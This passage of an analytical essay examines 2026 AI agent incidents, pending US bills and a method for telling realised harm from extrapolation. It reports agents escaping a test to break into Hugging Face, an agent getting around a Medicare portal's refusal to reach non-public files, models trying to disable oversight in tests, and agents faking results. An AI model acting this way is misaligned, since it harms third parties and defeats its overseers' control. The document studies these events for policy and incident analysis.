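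Lawmakers who fear runaway machines may still support audits and reporting. As Klonick notes, the AI Kill Switch Act includes incident reporting, the first item on her list. The Act's reporting rule is weak mostly because of the testing exclusion, which Congress could amend while keeping the shutdown power.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act, and it goes much further. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large AI developers would have to publish a safety plan, including how they decide whether to use a model internally, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The very largest would also need a licensed outside body to keep assessing whether their precautions were adequate. The bill would also let the Commerce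 Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

This bill also treats tests differently. Developers would have to report "critical safety incidents", which include "loss of control" of a model, with no exception for testing. The bill exempts only deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. It would therefore be much harder for a developer to avoid reporting an internal test that spilled into another company's systems. However, the bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control", so a company and a regulator could disagree about where it begins.

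The FRONTIER Act would provide two of the four measures Klonick wants, reporting and audits, along with a form of the shutdown power she distrusts. It doesn't address liability for harm to third parties and has no explicit rules on containment. Other bills fill some of these gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes these bills and several more.

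| Bill | Sponsors include | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Ability to shut systems down, emergency orders, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | Security standards for AI agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Right to sue over hacking by agents |
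| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Right to sue over hacking by agents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban on releasing superintelligence, pause in advanced development |

The last bill best fits Klonick's claim that existential framing leads to drastic remedies. But most of the bills, including one with "rogue" in its title, would regulate companies in fairly ordinary ways. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a press release from the New Jersey congressman's office, quotes him warning that AI agents are "running loose in our networks". His bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidance on how organisations can list the agents on their systems, check who built them, monitor them and withdraw their access. The security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in the same release, calls the bill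 the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act". That name suits the bill as the release describes it. If it was an earlier title, someone replaced it with a more frightening one.

Klonick's argument is stronger as a claim about limited time. Congress passes few large laws on any subject, and members who have voted for a kill switch may feel that they have dealt with AI. The FRONTIER Act would also be hard to combine with a separate shutdown power at Homeland Security, because it would make its own emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress may therefore have to choose between some of these remedies, even though one law could contain most of them.

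### Drama and calm both have beneficiaries

Alarm can lead lawmakers astray, as Klonick argues, but it can also get them to act on overdue rules. When the break-in happened, no federal law clearly required OpenAI to disclose it, and few people outside the field were asking for one. Klonick noted in July that neither company had responded by calling for regulation. By late August, Hugging Face's policy manager, Ian Reynolds, was asking for standard disclosure requirements, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

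Nat Purser works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, one of Klonick's preferred remedies, for all developers of the most advanced AI. She told AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and states had begun passing their own laws. She therefore has reason to welcome public concern about AI, whether or not stories about rogue machines prompted it.

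Playing down the break-in can also serve a purpose. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against a compulsory kill switch in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), where he described "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". The August reports contradicted that description, but his practical objections don't depend on it. He doubts the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and he fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety.

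Delangue concluded from the attack that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access to AI for every defender. That conclusion suits his company, which hosts open models. The following week, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools, and Newton regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort. OpenAI stood to gain from either version of events. Describing the model as unstoppable drew attention away from the company's negligence, but its models would have seemed safer to sell if people had thought of them as software following orders.

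### Did the framing change what Congress did?

The copy of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If the stamp is correct, OpenAI's account can't have led Lieu to write the bill, and the bill can't have been the "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident" that Reason's article warned about.

The break-in may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill, and it certainly affected how they promoted it. The takeover story could also have influenced the bill more generally, since a rule about machines that sabotage their own shutdown clearly recalls HAL. But the idea need not have come from a film. Researchers had also reported such behaviour in experiments, and Hamza Chaudhry, one of the bill's supporters, mentioned controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their oversight.

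The FRONTIER Act also began before the break-in, as a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. But the stamp on its text is dated 22 July, so they could have made late changes.

The evidence of influence is clearer in what legislators did next. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in August that he wanted to add explicit containment rules, and Defense One reports that the break-in had prompted the proposal. He described the danger as "an AI model getting out and going a little crazy". That is takeover language, and the remedy he drew from it is almost the same as that of Klonick, who ends her article by telling Congress to "regulate the door". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, responded by planning an investigation of OpenAI's role, according to IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing,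 auditing and disclosure.

These responses could all be reactions to the event itself. One company's models had broken into another company, and legislators would probably have wanted to act even if every headline had been sober. Researchers could isolate the effect of framing by varying only the headline and asking readers to rank shutdown powers, audits and liability, but no such experiment appears to have been published. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down, but gives no figures for the alternatives, so the poll doesn't show that voters prefer shutdown powers to audits.

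Congress has not yet agreed on a remedy. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. AP reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. It listed safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency first, then the kill switch, which it said "some lawmakers" want. One of the main disagreements was over whether federal rules should override state laws, which has little to do with whether people blame the machine or the company.

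## How to separate demonstrated damage from extrapolation

A member of Congress who wants a kill switch and one who wants audits both start from a report of damage that somebody else wrote. Such reports usually mix an account of what happened with a claim about what will happen next, and the two need different evidence. A reader can pull them apart in seven steps:

1. Establish what happened, and who checked it.
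2. Decide whether it was realised harm, a near miss, a test finding or some other hazard.
3. State who suffered, how much, and whether anyone can undo it.
4. List the conditions, meaning the instructions, the safeguards and any staging.
5. Ask what prevented something worse.
6. Write the prediction as a chain of claims, with the evidence for each.
7. List what is still unknown.

It helps to finish the first five before starting the sixth, because a vivid prediction makes it hard to read the record accurately.

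### Who checked the record

The people who know most about an incident often have the most to lose from it. OpenAI compiled the list of what its agents took from Hugging Face. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their own report is not an audit of that list, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

Outside investigators can also lack full independence. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice, partly because they had questions about how the company had compiled their data and what was missing from it. To their credit, they disclose in a footnote that they worried their work might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a body with a legal right of access would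 have had less reason to worry.

Even simple figures can change between a source and an article. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents took 17,600 actions over two and a half days, while The Next Web reports four and a half days. Both articles rely on Hugging Face's forensic work, so anyone who needs the right number has to check it there.

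### What kind of event it was

The OECD's definitions separate harm that happened from harm that could plausibly happen. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a framework with finer divisions. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) lists four elements that an AI harm must have: an entity, such as a person or a company; a harm that the entity experienced or could reasonably have experienced; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

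Some researchers call harm that definitely occurred a harm event, and harm that could reasonably have occurred a harm issue. One of their examples is a self-driving car that misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, which is a harm issue where the danger was imminent. If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue, because the same fault could hurt someone later.

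Under the framework, faults that developers catch during testing can also be harm issues, provided that harm was reasonably probable.

The pharmacist who catches the tenfold dose is a harder case. When CSET adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, it described near misses as events where only randomness, luck or "atypical intervention" prevented the harm. If the pharmacist checks every prescription against the patient's weight, the intervention was typical, and on a strict reading the event is an ordinary harm issue. If the pharmacist looked twice only because the patient was a neighbour, it is a near miss. The hospital should want to know which, because a catch that depended on knowing the patient may not be repeated for the next one.

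Requiring a direct link between the AI and the harm excludes some accidents that merely involve AI. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's AI had trouble recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians. The AI need not be the only cause, so the break-in at Hugging Face counts even if OpenAI's staff were also to blame, since it would not have happened if the agents had behaved differently.

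The framework is weaker on intangible harms. CSET classifies physical injury, financial loss and property damage as tangible, and lost privacy, discrimination and psychological harm as intangible. Its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case they reviewed, a Scottish football club's AI camera was supposed to follow the ball but kept following the referee's bald head. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call this a disappointment, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

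CSET's harm taxonomy for the AI Incident Database does not separate intangible harms that happened from those that might have, partly because the two are hard to distinguish. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to tell damage from extrapolation, because much of the harm in a break-in is loss of privacy, which is intangible.

### How bad it was, and whether anyone can undo it

Hoffmann and Frase left severity for later work. An earlier CSET scale, on the AI Incident Database website, runs from negligible to critical. Its "severe" level includes events in which a few people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". The site lists six incidents at that level, but readers can't tell from the label whether anyone died in them.

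MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to rate each of 13 kinds of harm. The earlier version had ten kinds and did not include psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) or child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model assigns the ratings based on reports in the AI Incident Database, and MIT says it agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

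Rating each kind of harm separately is an improvement, since a break-in can score high for financial loss and low for physical injury. But MIT's "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. An incident that caused a patient's kidney failure would get the same rating for physical harm as one that left the patient unharmed, if the kidney failure went unreported. The scale also applies to single incidents, so it misses harm that builds up across many, such as job losses.

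A severity level does not show whether anyone can repair the damage, so readers have to ask that separately. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and rebuild machines within days, but being sure that every copy of a private file is gone is much harder.

### When investigators find no harm

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the break-in, had two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, a researcher used an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check, and attackers stole a key for METR's account with public AI models. METR (2026) writes that "to the best of our knowledge" nobody accessed its more sensitive categories of data. It adds that the attackers could in principle have accessed some sensitive model output, but that it believes they did not.

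This wording separates what the attackers could have reached, what investigators found, and what the attackers did. A headline such as "No sensitive data stolen" would merge all three.

The more likely a search was to detect harm, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that an intruder copied patient records, and a search that would detect nine out of ten such thefts finds nothing. The chance that a theft occurred and the search missed it is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the chance that no theft occurred is 0.7. The probability of a theft therefore falls to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 percent. If the search would have detected only half of such thefts, the probability falls to about 18 percent. If the hospital never let the investigators into the records system, it stays at 30 percent.

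OpenAI's investigators were in that last position on the extent of the compromise, so it is not reassuring that their report mentions no wider damage.

Qualifications also tend to disappear when people repeat a statement. In July OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its findings, and reported no other activity "at that scale or severity", as The Next Web put it. OpenAI's review later found an earlier, smaller intrusion in Australia. The July statement may still be true, but anyone who had shortened it to "no other activity" was wrong.

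### Conditions and restraint

OpenAI has described what it told its agents to do, but its technical report omits the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The test comes with standard templates, which a company can use unchanged or rewrite. The incident would reveal more about the models' own tendencies if the prompt told agents to touch nothing outside the test than if it told them to succeed at any cost.

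Another condition is how much the agents can reason. According to Forlini, OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and they behaved worst when they had a very large reasoning budget and a task that might be impossible. Customers seldom create that combination by accident.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because the model may have had benign reasons for it. The essay adds that researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The Hugging Face case is a partial exception, since a closer look in August found agents that had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

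The fifth step, asking what prevented worse damage, guards against reading too much into an agent's restraint. The agents at Hugging Face ran destructive cloud commands only in a mode that shows what would happen. They were looking for information, and destroying servers would not have helped them find it, so their restraint is poor evidence of what they would do if it got in their way. Nico Waisman, the security chief at XBOW, made a similar point about the noisy attack, telling reporters that the agent "simply had no reason to be quiet".

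### Writing out the chain

One July headline declared that humanity was "no longer in control of its most awesome creation". To get there from the break-in, a reader has to accept at least five claims:

1. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into another company. The accounts of both companies and the agents' transcripts support this.
2. Similar agents would do the same with ordinary safeguards on. The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI found such attacks far rarer with ChatGPT's usual setup but did not publish the rates.
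3. They would do it often enough, and in enough places, to overwhelm the people defending those systems. There is little evidence for this in the July record, where one company's staff locked the agents out.
4. They would resist attempts to stop them. Neither OpenAI's account nor the outside investigation settles this.
5. They would end up with power over people. Nothing that happened at Hugging Face bears on this.

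Someone can consistently accept the first claim and doubt the fifth. If a step between the break-in and the forecast is weak, the forecast could still be true, but the break-in alone isn't enough evidence for it.

Reassuring predictions need the same treatment. Cal Newport expects such trouble to stay rare because companies will take more care. For that to happen, their competitors must also be more careful, and the precautions must keep working as models improve. OpenAI reports that it has tightened its monitoring, which is some evidence that companies are taking more care, but almost none that the precautions will keep working on better models.

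### Four cases

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines went to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests, and that the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that the information it did access included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

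Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the intrusion "obviously unacceptable" and said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". These statements are compatible because Albanese was talking about permission and Marles about damage. Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra.

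At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

In the fourth case, people use AI image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Hoffmann and Frase class this as an AI harm to reputation and mental health caused by misuse rather than system failure. It has almost certainly hurt more people than any of the other three cases, since their records list few private individuals who were harmed.

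Nobody has a complete count of the victims, some of whom may not know that the sexual images exist. Police and court figures cover only reported or prosecuted cases, and one prosecution can involve a single image or thousands. According to MIT, systems for generating video, voices and images now account for around half of the incidents reported to the AI Incident Database. That share includes sexual images along with other uses, such as fraud with cloned voices.

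| | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches | Sexual images made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who established the record** | OpenAI and Hugging Face; outsiders checked the agents' behaviour, not the extent of the damage | OpenAI and the Australian government, which opened a forensic investigation | Anthropic, in its own disclosure | Victims, reporters, police and courts, in many separate cases |
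| **Type of event** | Realised harm that began in a test | Unauthorised access with minor realised harm | Realised harm that began in tests | Realised harm through deliberate misuse |
| **Who suffered, and how much** | Hugging Face lost private data and credentials; agents also used or read four outside accounts | A government service; no evidence of access to patient records | Three organisations; the package ran on 15 systems | People shown without their consent; total unknown |
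| **Can anyone undo it?** | Credentials and machines, yes; copied data, not with certainty | Largely | Machines, yes; any copied data, not with certainty | Rarely, once copies spread |
| **Conditions** | Hacking test, product safeguards off, some impossible tasks | Routine research on an old portal | Misconfigured security tests | The generator often did what its user asked |
| **What prevented worse** | Hugging Face's staff locked the agents out | The portal stood apart from other Medicare systems and held non-sensitive data | Unclear | Often nothing |
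| **Tempting extrapolation** | AI is escaping human control | Agents will ignore any refusal | Every developer's models will do this | Nobody can trust a picture again |
| **Still unknown** | The exact prompt; whether the agents would have gone further | How often agents get around a refusal in routine work | Whether well-configured tests would have held | How many people have suffered |

The amount of damage an incident does is a poor guide to how strong a warning it is. The Australian Medicare case did much less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is more worrying in one respect, because the agent was looking up statistics, a job that millions of people might give an agent, while the agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. The sexual images do great harm but are almost no evidence about whether AI systems will escape control, because a person was in control throughout.

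### How much one event should change a reader's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far a missing condition can mislead readers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems like OpenAI's will escape ordinary containment at scale. Then one such system breaks out of a test.

The reader should ask how likely this event was if the claim is true, and how likely it was if the claim is false. Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and the rule for updating is

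new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 10 percent equals odds of 1 to 9. If the test's safeguards were off, a breakout was fairly likely either way, say 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 9. The probability is then 1.5 / 10.5, or about 14 percent.

Now suppose the article didn't mention that safeguards were off. The reader assumes they were on and thinks a breakout would be less likely in either case, perhaps 0.5 if the claim is true and only 0.02 if it is false. The ratio is 25, and the reader correctly reasons from the incomplete report that the probability of the claim has risen to about 74 percent.

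Another mistake is to count one event several times. A break-in covered in five stories, or involving five copies of one model, can seem like five separate pieces of evidence. If the event has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, counting it five times inflates the ratio to about 7.6.

| What the reader believes | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
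|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards were off | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Safeguards were on | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 74% |
| Safeguards were off, and this happened five independent times | 0.9 each time | 0.6 each time | 7.6 | 46% |

The same mistake gives absurd results with longer lists. In May 2026, METR published a report documenting 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Treating them as 44 independent events, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of about six million to 1. Many of the incidents probably share causes, such as similar training methods, and they varied in kind, from escapes to faked results. Together they are still stronger evidence than a single incident, because the agents came from several developers and one company's carelessness can't explain them all.

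A fair objection to the 14 percent is that the claim was about "ordinary" containment. If companies ordinarily switch off safeguards and miss alerts during their tests, then a badly run test is a sample of ordinary containment, and the breakout should count for more. People who agree on every fact about July can therefore still disagree about the likelihood ratio. It would help if they argued about how AI companies usually run their tests, which outsiders could investigate.

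### Harm that almost happened

Counting only realised harm would filter out takeover stories such as the drone that never flew and most of the panic about Facebook's chatbots, but it would also exclude the best warnings.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pharmacy's software produces 40 dangerous doses a year and that pharmacists catch each one with a probability of 95 percent. On average, two a year reach a patient. But the chance of catching all 40 is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13 percent, so roughly one year in eight passes without any injury. In such a year, a hospital that records only injuries would have no record of a problem, even though the software had produced 40 dangerous doses that near-miss reports would have captured.

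Aviation safety relies on records of near misses as well as accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that formal reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry collect extensive data on both, which investigators use to study single cases and look for patterns across many. For example, if a warning light fails to come on but the aircraft lands safely, nobody is hurt, but the owner still wants to know why the light failed.

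CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that preventing harm requires a better understanding of how it comes about "in practice, rather than in theory", and uses hundreds of real incidents to build that understanding. Studying incidents is a good corrective to speculation, but it works best for harms that are frequent and that people can survive and learn from. If thieves copied the files that make up a powerful AI model, the theft might hurt nobody for months. By the time it did, nobody could get the files back, so a rule that required confirmed injuries before anyone acted would take effect too late.

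Near misses belong in the record, but in a separate column. The old CSET scale wrongly gives a death and a near-death the same label, and counting only injuries leaves the near-death out.

### What METR wants investigators to find out

On 28 July, the day before its staff first went to OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with outsiders leading or at least reviewing the work.

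According to The Decoder's summary, METR thinks a full investigation should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants investigators to find out what caused the behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

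The August investigation answered many of the questions about the agents' behaviour but left gaps about safeguards and how far the agents would have gone. The second and fourth claims in the chain depend on that missing information.

To fill the gaps, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar earlier incidents. The most thorough test would be to remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour goes away. That would get closer to a cause than reading transcripts, because an agent's written reasoning may not show where the behaviour came from.

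METR concedes that all this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. It also has a stake in the proposal, because it would be an obvious candidate to do the work. In August it announced funding commitments of about $71 million, partly for investigating AI incidents.

Access is the main obstacle. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report by Wijk and colleagues praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this for serious incidents if companies won't offer it. Voluntary access is available now, but as Wijk and colleagues point out in a footnote, investigators who depend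 on an invitation have to think about whether they'll be invited again.

### Questions to put to any report

- Did this happen to real people or organisations, or only inside a test?
- Who says so, and has anyone without a stake in the answer checked?
- What did the victims lose, and can they get it back?
- What had people told the system to do, and which safeguards were off?
- Does the big number count victims, systems, messages or copies of one model?
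- If investigators found no harm, where did they look, and where could they not?
- Did a safeguard stop it from getting worse, or was it luck?
- Which sentence moves from what happened to what might happen, and what is the evidence for that step?
- How likely would this event have been if the frightening claim were false, or if the reassuring one were?
- Has anyone published a fuller account since?
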